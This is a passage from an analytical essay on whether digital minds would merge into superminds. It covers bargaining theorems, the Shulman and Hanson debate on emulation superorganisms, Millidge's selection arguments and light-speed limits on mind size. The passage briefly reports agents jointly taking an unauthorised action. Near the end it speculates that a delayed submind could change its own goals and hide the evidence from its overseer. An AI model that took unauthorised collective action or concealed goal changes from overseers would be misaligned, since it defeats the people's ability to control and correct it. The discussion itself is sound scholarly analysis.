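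*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses a version in which the second half of a cake is worth less than the first: half is worth 20 and a whole cake 30. Alice and Bob disagree about the cake's colour, again with 90 and 10 per cent. If whoever is right gets the whole cake, each expects 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing. No fixed weights can produce this bet. Whatever the cake's colour, Bob gets all of it if Alice's weight is below a third, they share it if her weight is between a third and two thirds, and she gets all of it if her weight is above two thirds. Whether they prefer to bet depends on how much they disagree. If each were only 60 per cent sure, the bet would be worth 18, and they would do better to share.

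Many small disagreements can still add up. Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 60 per cent every day and Bob puts it at 50. Each rainy day multiplies her weight relative to his by 1.2. After ten consecutive rainy days, her share of the weight has risen from 50 to about 86 per cent, although being good at forecasting rain doesn't make her goals any better. Critch remarks that the successor acts as if one hidden fact determined both how the world works and which goals are right.

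Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built such an agent in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. It moved around a grid on behalf of two members. The first wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five would fail. In a world where every move succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2, but each success multiplied the first member's relative weight by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After eight successes that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the agent's first move failed. The first member had believed this was impossible, and so lost all influence at once.

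### What the loser thinks afterwards

Suppose it rains and Alice gets the cake. Bob can still think he made a good bet and was unlucky, but he no longer expects to get 0.9. The deal now gives him nothing, while an equal split would give him 0.5, so he has a reason to stop the successor if he still can. Alice would have had the same reason on a dry day. Before they know the weather, both therefore benefit from making it impossible to withdraw.

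Desai and colleagues also estimated how the loser's expectations would change along the agent's path. From each point, they ran 100 simulations in a world that worked as the loser believed. The loser kept expecting the agent to reach goal 2 while the agent gradually gave more weight to goal 1. These expectations fell sharply only when the agent turned away. A loser may therefore seem content with a merger until shortly before wanting to leave it. Critch and Russell accept that such deals depend on the parties' willingness to uphold them once the bets are settled.

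### Whether the merger would hold

Before they merge, Alice and Bob have reasons to lie. Critch points out that members may exaggerate how well they would do without a deal, and may misreport their beliefs to make the successor's choices seem more important to them. In the bargaining example, Bob would do just as well by convincingly pretending that he could sabotage Alice's computers. Digital minds could let each other inspect their files, but a trained network's file doesn't list its goals, and the mind may not know them either. If Alice and Bob build a new successor together, both can at least check how it works, but they would still have to trust each other about the goals they put into it.

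Fresh copies of the same engineer would find verification easiest, because they know that they all started with the same motives. But they also have the least to gain from merging their goals, since they may differ only in whom they mean by "me".

The successor has no reason to break the deal. Critch's proof shows that its policy is best for a single agent that is unsure which member's outlook is correct, and such an agent doesn't regret its plan halfway through. Members who keep some power of their own could still break the deal, a case that Critch and Russell leave to future work. Alice and Bob removed this danger by shutting themselves down, but that leaves nobody to correct the successor if they described their goals badly.

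People and present AI systems may not have utility functions to merge. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, studied a much wider class of preferences, which covers many models of choice under uncertainty. He found that these preferences cannot be combined consistently unless the group's members and the decision-maker maximise expected utility and share beliefs. Agents that don't meet these conditions could still agree on how to make decisions together, even if no single set of preferences represented them all.

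### Coalitions and contracts

The AI researcher Richard Ngo introduced this approach in *Coalitional agency* and developed it in 2025, when he proposed thinking of every agent as a coalition of smaller agents that compete and cooperate, each of which is also a coalition. He objects that weighted sums are too inflexible. If Alice and Bob value cake in proportion to its size, a successor with unequal weights gives every cake to the same person. With equal weights it doesn't care who gets them, so the smallest bribe could make it give them all to Bob.

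Ngo suggests that the members should instead agree on a procedure that each does best by following honestly. If Alice cuts the cake and Bob chooses a piece, she has a reason to cut it so that she would be happy with either piece, at least if she doesn't know his tastes. She doesn't have to report her own tastes or his. A larger coalition might use a prediction market to form beliefs, auctions to choose plans and votes to judge the results. Ngo sees Critch's theorem as support for using prediction markets, since members gain influence by predicting well in both. He calls his proposal vague and tentative.

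A defender of weighted sums can reply that such procedures waste opportunities. Cutting and choosing gives Alice and Bob half a cake each, even though a bet on the weather would be worth 0.9 to each of them. This reply seems right for a single choice they can foresee. But Alice and Bob can't bargain in advance over every situation a successor might meet in a thousand years, and a procedure can deal with cases that neither of them imagined.

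It is less clear that a coalition is one agent. If three members rank plans X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, and no utility function fits those preferences. *Hierarchical Agency* criticizes theories in which agents vote and the result is a contract, because the whole is then a different type of thing from its parts. It calls for mathematics that would describe a group of agents as an agent in the same sense as its members, and says that no known mathematics does this well.

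For the cake, an ordinary contract would work as well as a merger. "Alice gets it if it rains, and Bob gets it if it doesn't" is worth 0.9 to each, and both keep their own computers and goals. A merged successor does better when something happens that a contract doesn't cover, because it can work out what would serve both members without a new negotiation. It also doesn't need a court to enforce the agreement. But two agents that could inspect each other well enough to merge safely could probably also detect most breaches of a treaty, so they may have the least need to merge.

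## Whether merged minds would outcompete separate ones

Merged minds could spread even if few minds wanted to merge. If they produced more than separate minds, or beat them in wars, they might end up with most of the computers. Shulman argued in 2010 that competition would favour superorganisms of emulations in this way, even though their members don't share thoughts. His argument can be put in five steps:

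1. A group whose members accept deletion can produce more with the same computers than a group whose members resist it.
2. Such a group can keep its members' values the same by repeatedly returning to a saved copy, so they can act together without courts or contracts.
3. When wages only just pay for hardware, even a modest advantage lets one lineage displace the others.
4. Such a group can also accept losses that would deter other powers from fighting.
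5. Therefore, unless a world authority prevents it, most emulations will come to belong to superorganisms.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that creatures with shared values can coordinate better. But he thinks the benefit may be small, and that keeping values the same may have large drawbacks.

### Deletion and productivity

A firm that ran only copies of its engineer at her most alert would avoid losing output to tiredness, distraction, boredom and sleep. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. For a longer job, such as the calculations for a bridge, the engineer could first study the plans. The firm could then save her again and give each part of the work to a fresh copy who already knew the plans.

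He expects larger gains from experiments with training. A firm could teach a million copies of the engineer in different ways, test them, use the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter their software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would probably leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so the firm could afford the search only if it could delete the failures and reuse their computers. Some successful methods might work only on this engineer, and the more of these there were, the greater her lineage's advantage over others would be.

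Hanson replies that contracts would secure most of these gains. The engineer could agree before copying that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He says farmers have long lived on similar terms, since those who couldn't get enough food from their land starved. Competition would somewhat favour emulations that accept such deals peacefully, but accepting them requires much less than devotion to a group.

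Shulman's strongest argument against relying on contracts concerns stolen copies. If an improved engineer copied herself as fast as she could, wages would fall, and whoever had paid for the experiments that improved her would recover little of the cost. Patents might limit the copying, but the temptation to steal would be greater than with any program today, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of firms' costs. A superorganism could choose not to make too many copies. Hanson answers that its members would need property rights anyway, to stop other lineages from robbing or enslaving them. Once those rights exist, he thinks, applying them among copies as well would add little expense.

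If competition is as fierce as Shulman supposes, though, capturing most of the gains may not be enough. Suppose that running copies could at best raise a firm's output from 1 to 3. A firm that uses contracts gets 2.8 and loses the rest to disputes over the terms. A superorganism has no disputes but uses a tenth of its output to test its members' loyalty, which leaves 2.7, so the firm wins. If the tests take only a twentieth, the superorganism keeps 2.85 and wins. Neither Shulman nor Hanson estimates how much output would be lost to disputes or loyalty tests.

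### Keeping values the same

Shulman thinks a state could staff its army, police and civil service with billions of copies of one trusted mind by resetting the copies before their values diverge. Hanson suspects this assumes that a mind's values are like a small file, so that using the same file throughout a large system would take no more resources than using many different ones. He doubts that values can be separated from the rest of a mind so easily. An engineer who learns to be patient with late suppliers gains a skill, but what she cares about may also change. So parts of a large system that adapt to different circumstances may develop different values, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of resources.

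Resetting the copies can also waste much of their training. If a copy needs two days to learn a job, it spends a fifth of its life learning if the firm resets it after ten days, and half if the firm resets it after four. Shulman proposes saving the copy again once it knows the job. But learning may have altered its values, so the firm would have to test it again. Hanson concludes that a superorganism of short-lived copies could innovate much less than a group of copies that develop independently.

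He also thinks that making human minds more loyal would probably reduce some other ability, such as mental agility, because genetic and cultural evolution have long favoured people who fit well into loyal teams. This argument is plausible for changes that evolution could have made, but less convincing for Shulman's experiments, which could include changes that no human population has ever tried.

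According to Hanson, values agree more closely within one animal's brain than within a family or species, and more closely within a team or firm than within a nation. Hamilton's rule, under which natural selection favours helping close relatives more than distant ones, may partly explain this, since the members of a family or a nation are not copies of one another. Emulations could be copies, so larger groups of them might stay united, at least until the copies had learned different things.

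Copies with identical values can still fail to coordinate. Two copies may both rush to repair the same server and leave the telephones unanswered. Coordination also depends on which values the copies share. A commenter on Hanson's post points out that emulations who all believed that the individual comes first would gain little of a superorganism's advantage. They would all need to be willing to put the group's commands above their own lives, but they could disagree about almost everything else.

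### Thin margins and heavy losses

Suppose renting a computer costs 10 a day and most emulations earn 10. A new lineage that earns 10.5 can offer 10.4 for every computer, which nobody else can pay, and still make a profit. Hanson replies that superorganisms wouldn't have the advantage once firms could use contracts, though he doesn't dispute that wages could fall this far.

A country could ban superorganisms, but Shulman thinks the ban would be hard to keep if the economy doubled every few weeks. Suppose two countries start with equal output, and the one with superorganisms doubles its output every three weeks while the one without them takes four. After 48 weeks, the first country's output will be sixteen times the second's. The second might then give up its ban, or the first might force it to.

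Shulman's example of a war that kills nine tenths of the attacker's own population also depends on fast growth. A population that doubled every two weeks could recover from such a loss in about seven weeks, provided enough factories survived. But the attacker would be weak in the meantime, which matters if there is a third power. Self-interested emulations might also be almost as willing to fight. If each kept a recent backup in a safe place and thought of the restored copy as herself, she would lose only a few days of memories by dying.

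Hanson accepts that coordination can bring enormous gains in war, but says it is far less clear how much of that coordination requires shared values. Human rulers have often sent people to die for aims those people didn't share. However, conscripts may desert, and a superorganism's soldiers presumably would not.

Hanson also objects that even if more value sharing were worthwhile, it would support groups only somewhat larger than today's. In an addition to his post, he predicts that all the workers who do a given range of tasks will be copies of one intensely trained emulation, which will make it a bit easier for them to coordinate.

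This objection seems right about some of Shulman's advantages but not all of them. Running workers at their best helps a firm of a thousand copies about as much as a firm of a billion. But a lineage with ten times as many computers can try ten times as many training methods, and so can keep increasing its lead. Shulman thinks a world authority could come from treaties that several superorganisms enforce together, and he doesn't claim that one of them would outgrow all the others.

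### The advantage of fast connections

A year before Shulman's paper, Sotala (2009) argued in *Individualistic upload societies realistic?* that competition would favour hive minds. He started from research that treats groups of people as systems for processing information. For example, when air traffic control tells an airliner's captain to change altitude, the other pilots hear it too and start adjusting before the captain has finished replying. If the captain misses a word, the co-pilot can supply it. Sotala reasoned that the most competitive societies would be those that process information fastest, so emulations would connect their minds, lose some individuality and outcompete any who stayed separate. Families of copies would have an advantage because they trust each other, and because a method that lets two of them share knowledge should soon work for the rest.

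The cockpit is an odd example for this conclusion. The crew works well with ordinary speech, and the co-pilot can correct the captain only because he listened for himself. Faster connections would help with some tasks, but Sotala doesn't show that the gain would outweigh the loss of independent checks or the risk that one damaged mind would harm the others.

### How strong the selection is

In Millidge's model, a policy with score S has a share of the surviving minds proportional to e^(βS), so small advantages matter more when selection (β) is strong. If merged minds score 1.0 and separate minds 0.9, the ratio between their shares is

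e^(1.0β) / e^(0.9β) = e^(0.1β).

There are about 2.7 merged minds for every separate one when β is 10, and about 22,000 when β is 100. One can also think of β as a number of rounds of copying. If the two types start out equally common and the merged type grows about 10.5 per cent faster in each round, their numbers will reach these same ratios after 10 and 100 rounds.

These ratios assume that the scores differ and stay fixed. Some differences between minds don't affect their success, so those differences can persist however strong selection is. A program for multiplying tables of numbers has to use a fast method, but the names the programmer gives the tables hardly matter. Similarly, selection might determine how a mind does business without affecting its taste in music. But being merged or separate probably affects success, because it changes how easily minds can work together.

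Slack also preserves diversity, because it lets minds survive without being the best. Near the best policy, a mind that differs from it by an amount x in some trait typically loses about ½λx² of its score, where λ measures how much the trait matters. If minds can afford to lose ε, the trait can vary by up to

√(2ε/λ)

in either direction. Let ε be 0.02. A trait with a λ of 4 can then vary by only 0.1, but one with a λ of 0.04 can vary by 1. A little slack therefore leaves plenty of room for traits that matter only slightly.

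Diversity is safest when a mind's success depends on what the others do. Suppose that designers and accountants each score 1.5 minus their group's share of the population. When each group has half, both score 1.0. If designers rise to 60 per cent, they score 0.9 and the accountants 1.1, so the accountants recover. Stronger selection restores the balance faster, although Millidge notes that populations of this kind can also go through endless cycles. His natural example, from a talk in December 2025, is plankton (Millidge, in *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*). They compete fiercely in water that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced all the rest. Each species has limited energy, so it can't be good at everything, and when one becomes very common, selection favours others that can exploit or resist it.

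However, a single supermind could run both designers and accountants in whatever proportion worked best, so this balance guarantees that both kinds will exist but not that they will be independent.

### If a mind could copy any strategy

The balance would fail if more of some quality made a mind more successful whatever its rivals did. Millidge thinks general intelligence might be such a quality. Humans can't outrun a tiger or outswim a dolphin, but they have built cars and submarines. If a more intelligent mind can carry out every strategy that a less intelligent one can, and more, specialising won't protect its rivals. A supermind that noticed a successful bridge designer could start running bridge designers of its own. The world would then be full of specialists, like the cells of a body, but none of them would own anything or choose its own goals.

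Merged minds would outcompete separate ones only under demanding conditions. Extra intelligence has to remain worth the resources it uses. A generally more capable mind also has to match every less capable specialist, which isn't true of people, since someone with a higher IQ may still be a worse accountant. And a mind can't copy an advantage that comes from someone's position, such as owning a harbour, by learning everything the owner does.

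Millidge finds such copying more plausible for AIs than for humans, because AIs seem able to learn almost anything. He once expected specialised systems to become more important, but changed his mind as large general systems began to do better. Their success so far is some evidence for his present view. But one general system can do many jobs without being the best at all of them, and people still decide who owns it.

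Millidge uses the term "internalization gap" for the benefits a supermind gets from independent minds but couldn't get by running the same minds inside itself. Suppose an independent accountant's work would be worth 100 to a supermind and an internal one's would be worth 97, so the gap is 3. The supermind will do better with its own accountant if negotiating with the independent one and checking her work would use resources worth 5, but it will do better to trade if they would be worth only 1. Faster communication makes it easier both to absorb minds and to trade with them, and Millidge says it is unclear which effect will be larger.

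Independent minds may be most valuable for exploration, because they try ideas that a supermind would reject. Millidge suggests that a supermind could imitate this by letting some subminds work on their own for long periods before merging them back in. This would reduce the advantage of independent minds only if the supermind were willing to leave alone projects it was sure would fail.

In his talk, Millidge applies the same reasoning to empires. Conquered land supports more soldiers, who can conquer more land, so by this reasoning the first empire should have taken over the world. He thinks it didn't mainly because rulers had to rely on other people. A pharaoh's general might make himself pharaoh, and officials might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in close contact with it, at least over distances short enough for signals to arrive quickly.

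Without those limits superminds could grow much larger, but Millidge doesn't treat it as certain that only one would remain. A mind with 30 per cent of all resources may be stronger than any single rival and still lose if the others unite. Minds might also join for one project and then separate, much as slime mould cells do. Inside a supermind, some subminds might start reproducing for their own benefit, which he calls mind cancer. If superminds grow by persuading other minds to join, they will have to offer values that newcomers can accept.

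### Why firms stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase explained the size of firms by comparing the cost of organising work inside a firm with the cost of buying it from outside. If it costs a firm 8 to manage its own cleaners and 10 to find, negotiate with and check a cleaning company, it will do the cleaning itself. As the firm takes on more jobs, its managers find it harder to keep track of them, and it stops growing when the next job would cost as much to manage inside as to buy from outside.

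In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers how AI would change these costs. He imagines a Google run by an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Copies of this AI replace the firm's 30,000 middle managers, and a central "mega-Sundar" keeps sending out specialised copies and absorbing what they learn. Patel suggests it might be worth spending $100 billion a year on computing for the mega-Sundar, because a single good decision could be worth billions. The firm could also copy whole teams that worked well together. Because workers could pass their internal states to one another directly, Patel expects almost no misunderstandings and much larger firms than today's.

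But he doesn't think one firm would inevitably take over the economy. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argues that a firm's internal plans need an outside test, which the market provides through profits and losses. The larger the firm, the more likely its departments are to meet internal targets that have little to do with what customers want. If one firm owned the whole economy, its customers couldn't take their business elsewhere. It could give more money and computers to departments that did well, as Patel suggests, but the same executive would then choose both the plans and the test. This is a good reason to expect the internalization gap to persist.

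Lower costs inside firms don't necessarily make firms larger, either. If AI managers reduce the cost of a firm doing its own cleaning from 8 to 2, and hiring a cleaning company still costs 10, the firm has more reason to grow. But if AI negotiators also reduce the cost of hiring the company to 1, the firm should hire it. Patel concentrates on the savings inside firms.

Copying could also multiply firms. Branwen argues that excellent companies haven't replaced all others by cloning themselves because companies consist of people, whom nobody can copy. An AI company could be free of that limit, but its clones might be separate competitors with different owners. The owners may prefer to keep the firms separate. Patel notes that human shareholders would know almost nothing about a firm compared with the AIs running it, and comparing its results with a rival's would be one of the few ways to check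 on the AIs. He gives only a 25 per cent chance that his essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

### Intelligence as a society

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that expecting one dominant mind misunderstands intelligence, because earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of organising many minds. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let people build on what earlier generations had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members fully understood. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep the grain accounts without knowing what they did for the economy. The researchers expect the next leap to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents, and to be more like the growth of a city than the growth of one mind.

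They find further support in today's reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In an earlier study, members of the same group found that models such as DeepSeek-R1 produce something like a debate between different perspectives, with questions and corrections. Encouraging this made the models more accurate, and models rewarded only for correct answers also began to do it more.

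This is good evidence that disagreement helps reasoning, but not that the minds who disagree have to be independent, because the whole debate takes place inside one model. If a model can supply its own critics, the internalization gap may be small, which strengthens the case for a supermind. The historical examples have a similar weakness, because a bureaucracy or a state is larger than the groups it replaced. An AI agent that splits into many copies and recombines their results, as Evans and colleagues describe, may be a society while it works and a single agent once it has finished.

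They argue more convincingly for separating power than for separating thought. They propose institutions in which AI systems with different values check one another, as courts check governments, so that no system regulates itself. A supermind could hold a trial inside itself, but it could also ignore the verdict. This gives people a reason to want many independent minds. But those minds might not survive competition with a supermind unless the institutions have enough power to protect them.

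### Whether today's copies act as one

The AI-testing organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents joined one unauthorised action. Experiments with games give a better idea of why AI agents cooperate and whether copies of one model behave like members of a superorganism.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which six players contribute to a shared goal and risk a collective loss if they fail. When all six players were copies of one model, several models contributed the same amount whether the risk was high or low. Yet the same models ranked the choices correctly when asked about them separately, and changed the ranking as the risk changed. Their cooperation may therefore have been a fixed habit. Because a group of copies with such a habit can look just like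 a group that has weighed the risk and decided to cooperate, the researchers also tested models alongside scripted players and other models. A habit of contributing could work well among copies but still let outsiders exploit them.

Copies may also cooperate for selfish reasons. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. A player who thinks the other will make the same choice with probability q might expect 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperation then looks better if q is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This reasoning, called superrationality, is controversial because neither player's choice causes the other's.

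Language models seem to use superrational reasoning. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), researchers told models how similar the other player was to them. More similarity could lead to more cooperation. It also made superrational reasoning more common, appearing in up to 96 per cent of the models' written explanations. Concern for everyone's welfare was mostly absent. Written explanations may not reveal what produced a choice, but these ones fit Hanson's view that agents can cooperate without devotion to a group. An agent that cooperates because it expects a good result for itself lacks the reason to accept deletion that such devotion could provide.

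Millidge suggests that more intelligent AIs might cooperate better because they would see the benefits of cooperation. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found instead that, among the models it tested, those that reasoned at length cooperated less. The models played a public goods game, in which a group does best if everyone contributes but each member does better by keeping their own money. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and the organiser doubles whatever they put into a pot and shares it out equally. If all contribute everything, they end up with 20 each, but each coin a player contributes returns only half a coin to that player. Better reasoning can evidently help an agent see the advantage of free-riding, at least in games where the others can't do much about it.

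Whether agents act for the group also depends on which model they run. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), models divided into egoistic and altruistic types, and the division persisted when researchers changed the instructions. Some altruistic moves left the agent worse off and the group better off. If altruism is a stable property of a model, all its copies start out with it, and a company could choose the model whose copies make the best team. Shulman imagined something similar for emulations, although losing points in a game is a much smaller sacrifice than deletion.

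Instructions can still change how well a group works together. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) reports on groups of agents that played a guessing game without talking to each other and with very little feedback on how the group was doing. With ordinary instructions, the agents' behaviour was linked over time, but they did little to coordinate towards the goal. When researchers gave each agent a personality and told it to think about what the others might do, the agents took on different, complementary roles, which made the groups act more like one unit.

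## How distance and delay limit the size of one mind

A supermind that kept absorbing its rivals would have to spread out, because computers take up room and need energy and cooling. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so they would take longer to cross the mind as it grew. Parts of a mind can share a thought only if signals can cross the mind in the time the thought takes.

Suppose a thought takes 100 milliseconds, which is roughly how quickly a human brain can act as a whole. Light travels 30,000 km in that time, more than twice the Earth's diameter, so a digital mind that thought at human speed could in principle fill the planet. A mind that ran a thousand times faster could be only 30 km across, roughly the width of a large city, and one that ran a million times faster could be only 30 metres across. These limits halve if each part also needs a reply. Real connections tighten them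 further. Light travels about a third slower in glass fibre, and a cable to the opposite side of the Earth has to run 20,000 km along the surface, so a one-way message would take the whole 100 milliseconds.

Beyond the Earth, the delays grow quickly:

| Distance | One-way delay at the speed of light | How long it seems at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Across the Earth | 0.04 seconds | 42 seconds |
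| Earth to the Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Sun to Jupiter | 43 minutes | 30 days |
| Sun to Neptune | 4.2 hours | 174 days |
| Sun to the nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |
| Across the Milky Way | about 100,000 years | about 100 million years |

Biological brains reach their limit much sooner. *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V* (2018), a design study for chips that would signal with light, uses a simple rule. Two neurons can synchronise only if

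d ≤ v/f,

where d is the distance between them, v is the speed of the signal and f is the frequency of their shared rhythm. Signals in the cortex travel at about 2 metres per second, so at ten cycles per second the neurons can be up to 20 cm apart, which is about the length of a human brain. Neurons that signalled with light could keep the same rhythm over an area as large as the Earth's surface. At a million cycles per second, they could do so only over the area of a large data centre.

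Some nerve fibres are much faster, but they are too thick for the cortex's dense connections. Even if every fibre carried signals at 120 metres per second, a brain would have to be smaller than about 0.11 cubic metres for its parts to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, according to AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. An electronic brain could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet that limit.

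### Size, speed and heat

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg (1999) worked out the physical limits on computers the size of planets or larger. He considered how densely engineers could pack processors and memory, how fast the processors could work, how long signals would take, and how to supply energy and remove heat. These requirements conflict, because spreading a machine out gives it more surface through which to lose heat but makes signals take longer to cross it.

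Sandberg measures delay by comparing the time a signal takes to cross a machine with the time of one processing step:

S = L/(vt).

Here L is the machine's length, v is the speed of its signals and t is the time of one step. For a brain, he takes a length of 0.1 metres, a signal speed of 100 metres per second and a step of one millisecond, so S is 1. If S is a billion, each part can take a billion steps while it waits for a signal from the other side.

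Sandberg then sketches three machines. Zeus is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 km. Its processors form a layer only 1,350 metres thick at the surface, and wiring fills nearly all the rest. A signal crosses it in a few hundredths of a second, but its processors take a step every trillionth of a second, so S is about 40 billion. Uranos is a swarm of machines that collects a star's light from as far away as the Earth is from the Sun. The average delay between its parts is 660 seconds, and S is about 700 trillion. Erasing a bit always gives off some heat, and Uranos can get rid of far more heat than Zeus. On Sandberg's figures, it could erase about 30 trillion times as many bits per second. Chronos is a 100-kilometre sphere of matter denser than an atomic nucleus. It is by far the smallest of the three but has the largest S, about 3 × 10²⁰, because its processors are so fast.

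Sandberg returned to the problem of heat in a later blog post, *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*. If a sphere gives off P watts per cubic metre and cools only by radiating from its surface at temperature T, its largest possible radius is

R = 3σT⁴/P,

where σ is a physical constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 3,600 kelvin, around the melting point of the toughest molecular materials, a machine that gave off as much heat per cubic metre as a human brain could have a radius of only 2 km.

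A machine that runs more slowly produces less heat, so it can be larger. With one kind of low-energy circuit, cutting the speed to 3 per cent reduces the heat a thousandfold, which allows the radius to grow from 470 metres to 470 km. But the machine is then a thousand times as wide, while a signal can travel only about 32 times as far in one step. Although the larger machine does more computing in total, it is less unified because it contains about 32,000 times as many regions that can each stay synchronised.

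A reversible computer avoids most of the heat by not erasing information. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (2021) calculates that making such a machine a thousand times larger in volume would let it do about 316 times as much computing, compared with 100 times for an ordinary machine. But each small part would work more slowly, and synchronising the parts would slow down even more. As energy became scarcer, synchronisation would almost stop. A shortage of energy might therefore divide a large machine even where the delay due to the speed of light was tolerable.

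Sandberg nevertheless thought that a very large mind might stay unified. In humans, fast low-level systems handle most perception and action, and slower systems step in when necessary. The conscious mind often takes credit for things that the faster systems did several hundred milliseconds earlier. He conjectured that a mind with many more such layers could be much larger without losing its unity at the top. The top layer would be very slow but feel as if it were acting in real time.

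The human case is very different. Delays within a brain range from about one to a few hundred milliseconds, while the top layer of Zeus would have to keep up with processors that take billions of steps before a signal crosses the machine. The top layer could also feel in charge without being in charge. If it learns only hours later what the lower layers have done, they have been making the decisions in the meantime.

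*The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (Curtis, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent discussion of the same problem, about swarms of computers that would draw energy from matter falling into the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Delays within a swarm could range from days to years, and might matter more than the supply of energy in determining whether it was one intelligence or a loose federation. Like Sandberg, the participants expected several layers, or "rates of cognition", with a slow global layer that shaped the goals of faster local ones. They did not settle whether the result would be one mind. The paper includes both the view that a brain could grow without limit if its design adapted to the delays, and a description of the swarm as an ecosystem of agents that sometimes cooperate and sometimes compete.

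They also show that sharing memories can take much longer than sending a message. In a swarm with a radius of 3.3 light years, an urgent warning from the centre would reach the edge in 3.3 years. But a single radio link of the kind they consider would take tens of thousands of years to send a zettabyte (10²¹ bytes), about as long as storage devices would take to travel around an orbit at that distance. Distant parts of the swarm could therefore learn of each other's decisions long before they had shared all their memories.

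### What delay does to experience, decisions and agreement

Shared experience allows the least delay. *Event Horizons, Spacetime Geometry, and the Limits of Integrated Consciousness* (Sendall, 2025) examines theories on which an experience is unified only if the parts that produce it can affect each other in both directions within a certain time. If that time is between 100 and 500 milliseconds, the parts can be at most 15,000 to 75,000 km apart. Beyond that distance, unity fails by "timeout", even though nothing in the system has broken. Sendall doesn't endorse any of these theories, and the limit doesn't apply if experience can be unified in some other way.

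The time allowed might also be longer for a slower mind. If slowing a mind a thousandfold also stretched its experiences a thousandfold, its parts could be at least 15 million km apart. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* (2019) points out that digital minds could adjust their clock speed so that a long wait seemed short. *Are mental states nonlocal?* (2020) describes a computer whose parts sit in space stations across the galaxy and take thousands or even millions of years to process each bit. If computers can have mental states, this one apparently could too. The paper asks what would unite the scattered bits in one experience, and what would separate them from the bits of other computers in between. A plausible answer to the second question is that a bit belongs to the computer if it affects the computer's later steps. The first question is as hard as it is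 for a brain. If each thought needed one exchange of signals across the galaxy, there would have been time for about 69,000 thoughts since the Big Bang, as many as a person who has ten thoughts a second has in under two hours.

Distant parts of a mind can make a decision together only if they can agree before the deadline. If two parts are a distance d apart and need n round-trip exchanges to agree, the decision takes at least 2dn/c, where c is the speed of light. Ten exchanges between the Sun and Neptune would take about 83 hours, which is fast enough to plan next year's construction but too slow to avoid a collision an hour away. Ten exchanges between the Sun and the nearest other star would take about 85 years.

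*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) explains that a distant sensor which only sends information makes an agent learn of events later but doesn't slow its thinking. The paper adds that only a limited amount of computing power can contribute to a response within a given time. If a supermind had a millisecond to respond to an attack, it could consult only computers within 150 km, even if it owned every computer in the solar system. Its size would therefore help it less in a fast fight than in a long war.

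Minds with identical designs can agree without contact. Two copies that leave for different stars with the same values and methods of reasoning will make the same choice if they face the same facts, so each can rely on the other to keep a plan. But they will soon face different facts. If one discovers that a reactor design tends to explode, the other will go on building it until a warning arrives. *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions* describes a "group mind" as an entity that pursues aligned objectives without destructive competition, and by that definition the copies could count as one. They would still have separate streams of experience, and neither could help the other with an urgent decision.

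### Empires and fast minds

Millidge thinks the whole solar system is small enough for one supermind. He points out that empires in the age of sail held together even though messages took months, and sometimes a year, to arrive. At light speed, a signal takes only hours to reach the outer planets, and at most about a year to reach the edge of the Oort cloud, a distant shell of comets around the Sun. He also expects a supermind to coordinate much better than human empires did.

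The empires are evidence that a centre can control distant places without sharing a mind with them. A Spanish viceroy in Mexico had orders from the king and a good deal of freedom in carrying them out, but the two men remained separate minds. Delay also led people to act on old news. British and American troops fought at New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Europe had signed a peace treaty. Many colonies eventually broke away, partly because of delay.

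The comparison also measures delay in calendar time, when it should consider how much a mind can do while it waits. For a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human, a message to Neptune seems to take 174 days, which is close to the delays of the age of sail. A message to the edge of the Oort cloud could seem to take a thousand years. At a million times human speed, even a message to Neptune would seem to take 475 years, and no empire has governed a province with a delay that long. Millidge partly accepts this point, noting that the delay has to be judged against how closely the parts need to synchronise, and that even delays of minutes or hours would allow a limited form of autonomy.

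A fast mind might divide long before it left the Earth. At a thousand times human speed, the largest region that could share a thought is about 30 km wide, and covering the Earth's surface would take more than half a million such regions. If computers filled them all, there could be half a million separate streams of experience. There could still be only one supermind, because a supermind in Millidge's sense needs final control over its dependent minds, not a shared experience.

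But delay also weakens control. If a dependent mind near Neptune ran at a thousand times human speed, it would experience a wait of nearly a year between sending a report to the centre and receiving a reply. It could use that time to change its own goals and hide the evidence. The centre could post an inspector there, but supervising the inspector would involve the same delay. The centre could also make all its parts run slowly, so that the delays mattered less. That would work only while every part obeyed and no outsider ran faster, since anyone running a thousand times faster could do a thousand years of thinking in one year.

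### Independence through distance

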